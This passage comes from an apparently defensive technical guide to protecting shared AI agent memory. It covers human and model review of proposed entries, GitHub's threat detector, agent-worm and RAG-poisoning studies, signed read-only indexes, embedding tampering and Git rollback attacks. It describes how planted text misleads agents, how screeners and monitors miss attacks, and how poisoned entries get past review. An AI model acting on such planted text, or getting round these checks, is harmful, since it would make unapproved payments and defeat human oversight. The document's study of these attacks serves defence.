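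| Kind of entry | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fact | A command needs a certain option | Run the command |
| Fact on record | A vendor's billing address | Look it up in a system that the agents cannot edit |
| Permission | Refunds need no approval | Ask the person who can grant it |
| Judgment | A vendor usually replies late | Compare it with past cases, or label it as an opinion |

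Permissions need the strictest check. A customer can correctly report a billing address but can't waive the company's approval rule, so the supervisor would reject the refund rule after asking who made the decision. But the supervisor has to know that the claim came from a customer, and the support agent's wording hides that.

Faulty code often crashes or fails a later test, while a false refund rule in memory produces a payment that goes through normally. But a memory entry may be only one sentence long, which makes it easier to read than a large code change. Results from code review therefore apply to memory review only by analogy.

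### When GitHub's detector raises an alarm or fails

In June 2026, GitHub's *Threat Detection* described three possible outcomes when GitHub Agentic Workflows screens an agent's requests:

- If the model finds a threat, the detection job fails and the workflow applies none of the agent's requests.
- If the detector itself fails, for example because of a network error, the workflow stops.
- If the model returns a warning, the workflow opens the pull request and adds a review that asks for changes. The review gives the reason and links to the run's logs, and a person has to review the proposal before it merges.

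The April 2026 version of GitHub's *Threat Detection* had only the first two outcomes. The warning suits doubtful memory entries because it keeps the proposal and shows the supervisor what to look for. The company still needs the branch rule that requires approval because, without it, a request for changes is only advisory.

The policy may be less strict in newer versions. GitHub's October specification refers to "warn-mode threat-detection failures" and requires one sensitive operation, approving workflow runs, to abort when such a failure occurs. This special rule suggests that some other operations can continue after a failure. The company can test this by deliberately making the detector fail in a test repository.

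The June page also gives two conflicting defaults for proposals that change protected files such as `AGENTS.md`. According to one passage, the proposal fails, but according to the table of options, the workflow opens it with a request for changes. A company that wants such changes refused should explicitly set the option to `blocked`.

The detector looks for prompt injection, secret leaks and malicious code, and the refund rule fits none of these well. GitHub lets the workflow's author add instructions, so the company could ask the model to flag any entry that grants permission or removes a check. The model would then judge what an entry is about, which is simpler than judging whether its wording is hostile.

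Blocking an entire run can discard many honest entries. Suppose the detector judged each entry separately, had a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, and stopped the run after one alarm. A session with ten honest entries would then be blocked 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the time. At 20 such sessions a day, the company would lose about eight runs and 80 entries daily. Blocking only the flagged entries avoids this, and also prevents one crude injection in a support ticket from causing the loss of everything else the agent learned in that session.

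A screener can also fail without reporting an error. GitHub's page includes a sample script that sends the agent's output to LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The script accepts any answer containing the letters "safe", so it also accepts "unsafe". The page points to a fuller implementation, but anyone who copied the sample would copy this fault. Submitting a known bad entry from time to time would reveal it.

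### Typed promotion in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, by Mingming Zha and XiaoFeng Wang, proposes a promotion rule that doesn't rely on anyone recognising hostile text. Zha and Wang first built a self-spreading attack. An attacker posts a message in a chat channel that an agent reads. The agent saves the text in a file that its software reloads on a schedule. At the next run, the text leads the agent to post a message that infects another agent.

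In isolated tests, the attack infected a chain of three agents in each of three open-source frameworks and crossed between frameworks. Nobody had to act after the first message. Removing an agent's ability to send messages stopped the spread but left the attack's text in its files. Removing its ability to write files kept the text out of them but didn't stop the spread. Removing both abilities stopped the attack, but also stopped the agent's normal work.

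Zha and Wang found 31 places where stored text could enter a model's context, 26 through the user prompt and 5 through the system prompt. They report that the models followed planted text more often when it was in the user prompt, where scheduled task lists usually appear. The company should therefore protect these lists as strictly as instruction files. The paper rates compliance only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unclear.

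Their defence separates candidate memory from trusted memory. Agents, automatic summaries and outside content can write only to the candidate store, which the software never loads automatically. A candidate $c$ enters trusted memory only if it meets every condition of a fixed rule:

$$\text{Promote}(c) = 1 \iff \text{Schema}(c) \land \text{SourceAllowed}(c) \land \text{ScopeAllowed}(c) \land \text{Auth}(c) \le A_{\max} \land \text{TTL}(c) \le T_{\max}$$

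A proposed memory entry must have an approved structure, come from an allowed source and apply within an allowed scope. Its authority must not exceed $A_{\max}$, nor its lifetime $T_{\max}$. The agent's software checks these conditions, so the model can propose an entry but can't authorise it. When the software later loads the memory, it shows the model only a fixed selection of fields, without the entry's original wording.

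The new billing address could fit such a structure, with a vendor number, the address, a source and an expiry date. The schema check rejects policy changes, tool permissions and free-form instructions for the future, so it would reject the refund rule even when a reviewer might believe it.

But a false address has the same structure as a true one, so the rule can't distinguish them. The source condition helps only if the recorded source is correct. A false address can pass if a stranger supplied it but the support agent names the vendor as the source.

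Zha and Wang tested the defence on only one of the three frameworks. The promotion rule, together with checks for known injection patterns, rejected the attack text. Combined with three other protections, the rule and checks blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and they report that ordinary work continued. But they don't give the number of attempts or say how many legitimate entries the rule rejected, and they leave measurements of delay for later.

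The paper also contains a proof that attacker-controlled text can't complete the cycle of being saved, reloaded and acted on. The proof assumes that the software controls every relevant read and action, and that anything written by a model that has read untrusted text keeps a warning label until an outside procedure removes it. Typed promotion is one such procedure, so the proof doesn't cover a false address that has already passed it.

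Zha and Wang acknowledge that their rule gives up free-form notes. A lesson such as "this vendor's accountant prefers a phone call before a large invoice, because two went missing last spring" doesn't fit easily into fields. The company could require typed entries only on the `merged` and `approved` branches and allow free-form notes on the lower ones. The support and sales agents would then keep their lessons, and finance would receive only typed entries.

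### What studies of code review measured

The most detailed evidence on review under heavy load comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

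| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Early 2025 level | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who review | Early 2025 level | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | Early 2025 level | 2.0 times as many |
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed with a human-written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
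| Approved by a human without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. These figures show that the company handled the extra work mostly through automated reviews and uncommented approvals. They don't prove that reviewers skimmed, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

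The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that their measures can miss defects and incidents. This rate would be an even weaker measure for a memory store, because somebody has to notice a false entry before reversing it.

Other studies differ on whether reviewers treat AI-written changes differently. He et al. compared changes by the same developer in the same month and found that the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge, but went through no extra rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds. It also cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review.

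*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. It counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than the author submitted a formal review. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use were reviewed. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

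What the study calls "fleet operators", the people who showed the strongest signs of automation, had the lowest review rates, at times below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, so AI can't explain the whole difference. These results may mean that the people who submit most get the least review. That would be a problem for a memory store, where a few agents submit every entry.

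In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Reviewers approved these pull requests faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. This supports enforcing owner approval for changes to vendor rules, because reviewers may not take extra care on their own.

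AI tools can help reviewers, but they don't appear to remove the problem of volume. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, while 13% used it to choose which pull requests deserved attention. The results don't support the idea that AI review eliminates the problem, but they can't settle the cause, because overloaded teams may be the ones that adopt AI review. A company that uses a model to summarize memory entries should still show the supervisor the original entry, since planted text could influence the summary.

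None of these studies planted known errors and counted how many the reviewers caught, so the 80% detection rate in the example below is an assumption.

Tests of model reviewers do use known attacks, and the results depend heavily on how those attacks are worded. PromptArmor, for example, caught most of the attacks that Torres and colleagues wrote as orders but only 6% of the polite ones. A single sensitivity figure for a screener therefore means little without a description of the attacks used to measure it.

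### Two hundred proposals a day

Suppose 1% of the company's 200 daily proposals, or two a day, are poisoned. Suppose also that a reviewer spends two minutes on each proposal and catches 80% of the poisoned ones. Reviewing everything then takes 6 hours and 40 minutes a day and lets through an average of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 poisoned entries a day.

GitHub's specification lists manual approval among the inadequate traditional defences because it creates bottlenecks. At nearly a full working day of reading, that objection is fair. A screener can reduce the work by choosing which entries a person reads. If it catches 95% of poisoned entries and raises a false alarm on 5% of honest ones, the daily figures are:

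$$\text{flagged} = 2 \times 0.95 + 198 \times 0.05 = 1.9 + 9.9 = 11.8$$

$$\text{poisoned entries let through} = 2 \times 0.05 + 1.9 \times 0.20 = 0.1 + 0.38 = 0.48$$

The person now spends about 24 minutes a day instead of 400. The other 188 entries merge without anyone reading them. As a result, 0.08 more poisoned entries are merged a day, or roughly one every 12 or 13 days.

This calculation assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the screener's. The table shows the results under other assumptions, and under a stricter arrangement in which a person reads every entry and either reviewer can block it.

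| Arrangement | Assumption about errors | Minutes a day | Poisoned entries let through a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads everything, no screener | 80% detection | 400 | 0.40 |
| Person reads only flagged entries | Independent | 24 | 0.48 |
| Person reads only flagged entries | Person would also miss whatever the screener misses | 24 | 0.40 |
| Person reads only flagged entries | Screener catches 6% of this attack | 20 | 1.90 |
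| Either can block, person reads everything | Independent | 400 | 0.02 |
| Either can block, person reads everything | Person also misses whatever the screener misses | 400 | 0.10 |

When the person reads only flagged entries, a poisoned entry gets through if either reviewer misses it. Shared blind spots then slightly reduce the number that get through, because the two reviewers miss more of the same entries. In the stricter arrangement, a poisoned entry gets through only if both reviewers miss it, so shared blind spots multiply the number that get through by five. That arrangement would also block the 9.9 legitimate entries a day that set off false alarms.

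The attacker's choice of wording matters far more. A screener's 95% catch rate is an average over a set of test attacks, and an attacker who finds a style it misses will keep using that style. If the screener caught only 6%, as PromptArmor did on polite text, an average of 1.9 of the two daily poisoned entries would get through. The reviewer's workload would fall slightly, so nothing in the queue would look wrong.

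The company can detect such a collapse by having a reviewer also check 20 randomly chosen unflagged entries a day, which takes 40 minutes. The reviewer would find a missed poisoned entry about once every four months if the screener works as promised, but about once every six days if its sensitivity is 6%.

False alarms may also teach the reviewer to dismiss flags, since about ten of every twelve flagged entries are legitimate. If the reviewer caught 50% of the bad entries among those flagged instead of 80%, the number of bad entries let through would rise from 0.48 to 1.05 a day. Including a reason and a short list of the entry's sources with each flag would help.

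An attacker who can resubmit a rejected entry gets more chances to pass the screener. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, ten attempts would give a 40% chance that at least one passed. The company should send reworded versions of a rejected entry straight to a person. It should also leave off the option in GitHub's configuration that lets a later review without objections dismiss the same workflow's earlier blocking reviews. That option is convenient when a developer has fixed a bug, but here a second run that misses the problem could dismiss a review that correctly blocked the entry.

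### Requiring several reviewers to agree

Instead of relying on one screener, the company could ask $n$ reviewers and merge an entry only if at least $k$ approve. If each reviewer independently has a probability $p$ of being fooled by a poisoned entry, the entry passes with this probability:

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

With three reviewers, two required approvals and a 5% chance of fooling each one:

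$$P = 3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725 = 0.725\%$$

At two poisoned proposals a day, one would pass about every 69 days, compared with one every ten days with a single reviewer. The number of required approvals also affects honest entries. The next table assumes that each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them.

| Approvals required out of three | Chance that a poisoned entry passes | Honest entries rejected a day |
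|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.725% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 28 |

Requiring two of three approvals is a reasonable compromise given these figures. The forge would normally count the approvals, though the company could enforce the threshold with cryptographic signatures instead.

The formula fails if the three reviewers are copies of one model. They have the same training and usually read the same text with the same instructions, so wording that fools one will probably fool the others. In the extreme case, 5% of poisoned entries fool every copy and the rest fool none. Each copy still has a 5% error rate, but the chance that at least two of the three approve a poisoned entry is also 5%, about seven times the calculated figure. An attacker who discovers one of those wordings can use it every time.

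Partial overlap also does damage. Suppose the three reviewers give the same verdict in a share $r$ of cases, because of a common weakness, and judge independently in the rest:

$$P = r \times 5\% + (1 - r) \times 0.725\%$$

If $r$ is 10%, the result is 1.15%, more than 1.5 times the independent figure. If $r$ is 50%, it is 2.86%. The company can estimate the overlap by giving all three reviewers the same known poisoned entries and counting how often they miss the same ones.

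GitHub's detector uses the same AI engine as the agent by default, so text that misled the agent may also mislead the detector. The workflow's author can choose another engine, which should help somewhat, but the same text may still mislead both. The hostile texts that Yang and colleagues tuned against one model also worked on three others.

Giving the reviewers different evidence is likely to help more than adding another model. For the refund rule, the three reviewers could be a model that checks the entry for suspicious instructions, a program that searches finance's approval records for the decision behind the rule, and the finance lead. The customer's polite wording might fool the model, but it wouldn't affect the search, which would find no such decision.

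## Serving agents from a read-only index

A merged entry helps an agent only if the agent can find it. If the company approved all 200 proposals a day, its store would hold 73,000 entries after a year. At 50 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), an agent would have to read about 3.7 million tokens per session to see them all. Instead, the agent can search an index, a structure that maps words or embeddings to entries, and put only the best few matches in its context. But the rules on `main` don't protect the index, because it is a copy.

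### How a writable index bypasses the repository

Suppose the support agent can't push to `main`, but the database key it uses to search the index also permits inserts. After reading the outsider's ticket, the agent inserts the false refund rule. The finance agent's next search returns the rule, although no commit contains it and no reviewer has read it. The Git history is still correct, so an investigator who examines only the repository won't find the cause.

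The database may not reveal the change either. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), a paper on hiding data in stored embeddings, surveyed the major vector databases and found that none checked where an embedding came from when reading it or kept a tamper-evident record of later changes.

A read-only index closes this route. A single program, the builder, creates the index from approved commits, and agents can query it but not change it.

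### Building and checking the index

The builder needs permission to read the repository and to write to the place where it publishes the index. No agent should have access to the builder's credentials. Each build goes through these steps:

1. The builder makes a fresh clone and selects the latest commit on an approved branch. It builds a separate index for each integrity level, so the finance agent's index never contains entries from `unapproved`.
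2. It checks that the write gateway or the forge signed the commit, and that the commit descends from the one behind the previous index. The second check fails if someone has replaced the branch's history.
3. It extracts the entries from the permitted folders, keeping each entry's path and ID. It ignores symbolic links, which could point to a secret file on the builder's own machine.
4. It builds a keyword index, computes an embedding for each entry, or does both.
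5. It records the commit hash and other details in a manifest, then signs the manifest.
6. It publishes the finished index under a new name and switches readers to it, so nobody searches a half-built index.
7. Before using the index, a program outside the agent's control checks the signature, the hashes and the index's age.

The manifest might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
commit:        9f3a...
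sequence:      412
selected_at:   2026-10-07T12:00Z
expires_at:    2026-10-07T21:00Z
embedding:     model name and exact version
splitting:     one entry per record
index_sha256:  c41d...
```

The sequence number and expiry time prevent an attack that a signature can't detect. Someone with access to the published files could replace the current index with last month's, from before the finance team wrote the correct refund rule. The old index's signature and hashes would still be valid. A reader that stores the highest sequence number it has accepted would reject the old index, and a reader without a stored number would reject it because it had expired.

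*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested similar checks on signed bundles of documents for devices without an internet connection. Signatures and hashes alone stopped three of nine attacks. Adding checks on version, expiry, revocation and compatibility stopped the other six. Verifying a bundle took about 4.5 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, low-cost computer, so readers can repeat the checks often.

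If a check fails, the reader should reject the index. The finance agent then has no memory to consult and should ask a person to approve the refund.

### Checking that embeddings match the text

An attacker who controls the embeddings can change the search results without editing any notes. For example, an approved note saying that small refunds need no second signature could appear first when the finance agent asks about large refunds. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis studied this attack in a follow-up paper, *Signed but Steerable* (2026).

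An auditor can recompute each embedding from its text, but different machines produce slightly different numbers. The obvious solution is to accept small differences, measured by the cosine of the angle between the stored and recomputed embeddings. Let $\theta_g$ be the angle between a query and the correct entry, and $\theta_c$ the angle between the query and the closest wrong entry. If the auditor accepts any cosine of at least $\tau$, an attacker can put the wrong entry first when:

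$$\theta_c - \theta_g < \arccos \tau$$

A tolerance of $\tau = 0.999$ lets an attacker rotate an entry's embedding by about 2.6°. If the correct entry is 30° from the query and a wrong one is 32° away, the attacker can bring the wrong one to 29.4°, so that it ranks above the correct one. In tests on a standard set of questions, this tolerance left 25% of queries open to attack with one embedding model and 17% with another.

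Many databases also compress embeddings, which forces the auditor to accept larger differences. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis attacked a compressed index of 57,638 documents built with the FAISS search library. All 60 altered embeddings passed the audit, and the attacker's document came first for 25% of the target queries. The researchers then recomputed the compressed codes from the text and compared them with the stored codes, which caught all 60 alterations. They also replaced the stored codes with the recomputed ones.

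The company can largely avoid the problem by having the builder compute every embedding itself and never accept one from an agent. A second machine can guard against a compromised builder by rebuilding the index from the same commit and comparing its compressed codes with the builder's.

### File mounts and search services

The company can give agents the approved entries as a read-only folder, or let them send queries to a search service.

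| | Read-only file mount | Read-only search service |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Every file in the folder | The best few matches |
| What prevents writes | The sandbox's filesystem | A credential that permits only queries |
| When a new index takes effect | At the next session, if each session keeps one copy | At the next query |
| How to block one bad entry | Replace the folder | Filter it out of the results |
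| Main weakness | An agent with administrator rights in the sandbox may be able to change the mount | The agent can't see what the service left out |

A mount suits agents that already search files with ordinary commands, and it works without a network connection. A service is safer for the finance agent because a correction takes effect at the agent's next query. But a compromised service could leave the correct refund rule out of the results it returns.

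*V3DB* (2026) addresses this weakness for search services that outside companies run. The service publishes a short fingerprint of its index. On request, it provides a cryptographic proof that a result came from a correct search of that index, without revealing the index's contents. A company that runs its own service can use a simpler check, repeating a sample of queries on a second copy of the index and comparing the results.

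### Anthropic's memory stores

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a versioned memory for its Managed Agents service that doesn't use Git. Each memory store is a collection of text documents that appears as a folder in the agent's sandbox. The agent can read and write to the store by default, but if a developer attaches it as `read_only`, the filesystem rejects any write the agent attempts.

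The default is risky for a shared store because changes sync across the sessions that share it. The false rule could spread from a support session to a finance session without anyone's approval. The company should therefore set every shared store to `read_only` and let only its build program update the contents, through the API.

Every change creates an unalterable version that records which session made it. But each version covers only one document, while a Git commit identifies the state of the entire store. To record which approved state the agents are reading, the company would have to store the commit hash in a separate document.

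Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and recent versions of existing documents for longer. A company that wants a full history has to export it. Each store holds at most 10,000 documents, a limit the five agents would reach in 50 days if every entry had its own document. A session can attach up to eight stores.

On customer-run machines, the folder is a downloaded copy that Anthropic's software keeps in sync, not a live mount. The company should test on those machines that an agent's attempt to change a read-only document fails and doesn't reach the shared store.

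### What Rekal measured and what it asserts

Guo treats the index as disposable. In Rekal, Git holds a permanent record of coding sessions, and each machine builds its own index from it. A rebuild updates the index and removes anything that someone wrote directly into it, but those edits can mislead agents until the rebuild.

Guo measured how well the index finds past sessions. Each search scores 1 divided by the correct session's position in the results, and the final score is the average across searches. A perfect score is 1, and always ranking the correct session second would give 0.5. On a collection of about 1,400 sessions, simple word matching scored 0.005 on raw transcripts and 0.021 on cleaned ones. Rekal's standard index scored 0.225, and the best configuration scored about 0.31.

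Search results can also make answers worse. In a 12-question test, a second model judged whether the agent had enough information to answer. A summary of the project's structure alone scored 0.63 out of 1. Adding every retrieved session lowered the score to 0.29, and adding only high-confidence results lowered it to 0.50. The test is small, but it suggests that a memory search should sometimes return nothing.

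Rekal shares only sessions with merged code, and it keeps memory from other repositories in the local index, where it can't be pushed. The claim that these safeguards contain hostile entries rests on Rekal's design, because the experiments don't test either one with such entries. Reviewers approve the code but may never read the conversation, so a session that fixes a real bug could carry a false statement about refunds into the shared record.

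### When reviewers approve the poison

A read-only index serves approved errors unchanged. In their first study, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis put false passages in a validly signed bundle, and the bundle passed every check. They then asked the model 30 questions it had previously answered correctly. The model got none right and gave the attacker's answer to 14. Thirteen of those 14 answers also passed checks on the search score and on whether the retrieved text supported the answer.

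One or a few false entries can be enough to make a model give a false answer, even in a very large collection. In *PoisonedRAG*, the best-known early study of this attack, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) targeted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program retrieves texts for a model to use in its answer. Each planted text combined wording close to the target question, so that the search would find it, with a false claim for the model to repeat. With five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

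Later attacks needed only one text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, in which a text describes the true answer as outdated and the false one as current. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such attacks on collections of millions of texts. Their own attack, Monologue, uses a text that describes the true answer as historically correct and then adds an invented correction with a date. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter model.

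| Attack with one text per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 34% | 33% | 14% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 65% | 49% | 60% |
| Monologue | 82% | 82% | 40% |
| Monologue against the most effective defence tested | 30% | 46% | 21% |

The most effective defence, ASTUTE, compares the retrieved text with what the model learned in training. That would help little with the refund rule, because the training data is unlikely to include the company's private policies. A dated correction may also look normal to a reviewer, since real policies change.

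*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 61% to 91% in independent tests of a similar attack. The collections tested were much smaller, from 115 to 9,139 genuine texts, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. In the largest collection, the attack succeeded 61% to 63% of the time. The company's store would reach 9,139 entries in about 46 days.

Ordinary search pipelines can weaken some attacks. Many split documents into short pieces, then reorder the results with a second model called a reranker. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that after a PoisonedRAG document was split, its highest-scoring piece kept only about 32% of the original similarity score. An attack designed for split documents kept about 81%. Splitting offers little protection to a memory store, because an entry such as the refund rule already fits in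 one piece.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 poisoning methods and seven defences, in which combined defences worked better than single ones but still let some attacks through.

### Copies that outlast a deletion

If the company deletes the false rule from `main`, the current index still contains it until the builder publishes a new index. Even then, the rule may survive in saved search results, summaries or the context of a running session. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how deletion often changes one copy of a record but leaves the summaries and embeddings derived from it.

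In *Lightfoot* (2026), a document search system designed for exact deletion, deleting a document also requires clearing its saved extracts and in-memory embeddings, removing log lines that cite it, and invalidating any topic summary that covered it. The company can get part of this effect by labelling every saved result and summary with the commit hash of the index it came from, and ignoring those with an old hash. It should also restart sessions that have already retrieved the rule.

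Deleting an entry directly from a vector database may leave its data on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) examined three implementations of a common index type and recovered deleted embeddings from the raw files. This matters mainly for private data, since an attacker needs access to the storage. Building a new index and erasing the old files keeps these embeddings out of the live index, although backups may still hold them.

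An agent's private notes bypass the index. If the finance agent saves an outsider's claim in its notes, it can act on it in the next session, no matter how often the company rebuilds the index. The company could erase the notes after each session, but the agent would then lose what it had learned.

As a narrower control, the payment program can require the ID of an approved rule before it skips the second signature. The program looks up the ID in the current index and checks that the rule covers the payment. A private note has no such ID, so it can't authorise a refund. The check still accepts a false rule if a reviewer approved it.

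### How long a correction takes

Let $R$ be the longest time an entry waits for review, $B$ the time between the starts of two builds, and $T$ the time one build takes, all in hours. An approved entry can just miss a build and wait almost $B$ hours for the next one. If every build succeeds, the longest delay before agents can find it is:

$$D_{\max} = R + B + T$$

A correction that follows the same path can take just as long, measured from when someone proposes it. If reviews finish within 24 hours, builds start every four hours and each build takes 15 minutes, the maximum is 28.25 hours. The table compares this with faster paths, assuming that an authorised person can approve an urgent removal within 30 minutes.

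| Path | Calculation | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| New entry or ordinary correction | 24 + 4 + 0.25 | 28.25 hours |
| Ordinary correction, with a fixed file mount and six-hour sessions | 24 + 4 + 0.25 + 6 | 34.25 hours |
| Urgent removal with an immediate build | 0.5 + 0.25 | 45 minutes |
| Urgent removal through a block list that the service checks at every query | 0.5 | 30 minutes |

If a refund request for the vendor arrived every six hours, the finance agent could handle four or five during the ordinary delay, but usually none with the block list. Building the index every hour instead of every four would save at most three hours. Most of the delay comes from the review queue.

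The build schedule also determines the expiry time. If no build fails, an index's commit is $B + T$ (4.25 hours) old when the next index replaces it. One failed build raises this to $2B + T$ (8.25 hours). The nine-hour limit in the example manifest therefore allows for one failed build. It also limits how long someone who blocks new builds can keep an old index in use.

The urgent path should only remove entries. If it could add them, an attacker would use it to avoid normal review. A compromised agent could also do harm by hiding the correct refund rule, so only named people should be able to use the block list. The finance agent should also ask for approval when a rule is missing, so that a mistaken removal delays a refund instead of causing the agent to pay one without approval.

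## When the Git host or an administrator is compromised

The index builder checks each commit before it publishes anything, but it gets those commits from the forge. The forge stores the settings for required approvals, path owners and the ban on force pushes in its database. A clone contains the repository's objects and refs but none of these settings, so an agent can't tell from its copy which rules applied when an entry reached `main`. The clone does include the `CODEOWNERS` file, but it has no effect unless a forge enforces it.

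An administrator, or someone using a stolen administrator account, can switch off required review, push the false refund rule to `main`, and switch review back on a minute later. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, a paper by Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues for the 2025 security conference NDSS, describes this trick. The forge's audit log may record it, but a compromised forge can drop or reorder entries. Ordinary users can't check the rules either, because forges show the full rules only to people who can change them.

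### How a host brings back a deleted rule

A compromised host doesn't need to add anything to the store. Suppose a reviewer once approved the false refund rule by mistake, and the company has since removed it:

```
C0 <---- C1 <---- C2 <---- C3
                  |        |
                  |        main, where the company left it
                  |
                  main, as the host presents it
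```

Commit C1 adds the false rule, C2 records a vendor's new address, and C3 removes the false rule. The host changes `main` to point to C2 instead of C3. Every hash still matches and C2's signature is still valid, because Git signs commits, not refs. An agent that freshly clones the repository gets the false rule again, and the finance agent pays the next refund without approval.

If an agent's clone already contains C3, an ordinary merge after the rollback to C2 keeps C3, because C2 adds nothing new. The fresh clones recommended earlier as a defence against planted Git settings don't have this protection. The index builder can still detect the rollback by checking that each new commit descends from the last one it indexed, but only if it indexed C3 before the rollback.

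*On omitting commits and committing omissions* (Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues, USENIX Security 2016) identified this family of attacks and confirmed that they work on a standard Git server, GitHub, GitLab and other hosts. The attacker can be the host, someone who intercepts its traffic, or a developer with write access.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Effect on the shared memory |
|---|---|---|
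| Rollback | Points a branch to an older commit | A correction disappears |
| Teleport | Points a branch to a commit from another branch | Unreviewed entries appear on `main` |
| Deletion | Removes a branch or tag | New clones give no sign that it existed |
| Temporary withholding | Hides a commit, then restores it | An agent acts on old memory, and the store looks normal afterwards |

A teleport can become permanent without further action by the attacker. In an example from Torres-Arias and colleagues, a developer pulls the wrong version of the main branch, merges it with new work and pushes the result, making the untested code part of the real history. An agent whose software pulls and merges automatically could do the same with another agent's unreviewed notes.

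Writing the branch name into each commit would not prevent a rollback, since C2 was on `main`. Git also offers push certificates, in which the person pushing signs the branch's new position. But the host stores the certificates, so it can withhold them or present an old one with the old history.

### A signed log of every change to a ref

Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed a "reference state log" that the repository's users write and check themselves. Each push adds an entry containing the branch name, the new commit, a hash of the previous entry and the pusher's signature. In tests on the five most popular repositories on GitHub, the log added at most 6.5% to a repository's size and about two seconds to each push or fetch.

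gittuf, an open-source tool from researchers at New York University and the New Jersey Institute of Technology, builds on this log. The entry for the removal of the false rule would look like this:

```
ref:       refs/heads/main
targetID:  C3
number:    57
```

gittuf stores each entry as a signed Git commit whose parent is the previous entry. If the host presents `main` at C2, the log still names C3 and a client that checks it will reject C2. The host could hide entry 57 as well, but any client that already has that entry would notice that the log had shrunk.

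The host also can't easily end the deception. Suppose it hides an entry by Alice from Bob and Carol, who then add their own entries after the one before hers. Alice's log now differs from theirs. To give Alice their entries on top of her own, the host would have to sign new versions of those entries with Bob's and Carol's keys.

### The policy and how clients check it

The log shows who moved a branch, and gittuf's policy determines who was allowed to. The policy is also stored in the repository, as signed files. A root of trust at the top lists the owners' keys and the number of owners who must sign a change to it. Rule files below it list branches, tags or folders, the keys that may be used to sign changes to them, and how many of those keys are required.

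An owner can also delegate part of this authority. For example, the head of finance could let an accountant change `vendors/` but not `AGENTS.md`. gittuf records each new version of the policy in the log, so a client can look up the rules that applied to any earlier change.

If `main` requires two keys, a change goes through these steps:

1. One key holder reviews the change and signs an approval, which gittuf stores separately from the log. The approval names the branch, its current commit, and the hash of the files that should result.
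2. A second key holder merges the change and signs the log entry.
3. Each client fetches the log and checks that it only adds to the copy the client already has.
4. The client finds the policy in force at that point and checks that the second person's key may move `main`.
5. It looks for the matching approval and checks that a different authorised key signed it.
6. If the policy protects any of the changed files, the client also checks who signed the commits that changed them.

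The approval includes the current commit so that nobody can reuse an old approval to move the branch backwards. It identifies the resulting files rather than the new commit because a commit's ID depends on the commit's creation time.

If a check fails, any client with permission to push can repair the branch. It adds a log entry that revokes the bad change, then a new commit that restores the last valid files. gittuf adds a commit instead of moving the branch back because clients that already have the bad commit would appear to be ahead of the forge and would keep it. The repair also revokes every later change to that branch, including valid ones, because they build on the bad one. If the company merged 50 good memory entries after the false rule, someone would have to apply them again.

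### What the NDSS paper tested

Yelgundhalli and colleagues assume that an attacker may control any developer, any bot or the forge. The attacker may weaken the policy, tamper with the log or accept changes that break the rules. The paper excludes broken cryptography and "freeze attacks", in which the forge keeps serving an old state.

To measure storage and checking time, the researchers added policies and log entries to the repositories of Git and of Kubernetes, a large system for running software on many machines. The Kubernetes policy had one rule for the main branch, 30 rules covering nearly 12,000 files, and more than 2,400 keys. The additions increased storage by between 0.7% and 3.6%. The table shows how long one computer took to check a given number of pushes.

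| Pushes to check | Git, branch and tag rules | Kubernetes, branch rule | Kubernetes, branch and file rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 2.9 s |
| 100 | 0.7 s | 2.7 s | 47 s |
| 1,000 | 1.5 s | 22 s | 413 s |

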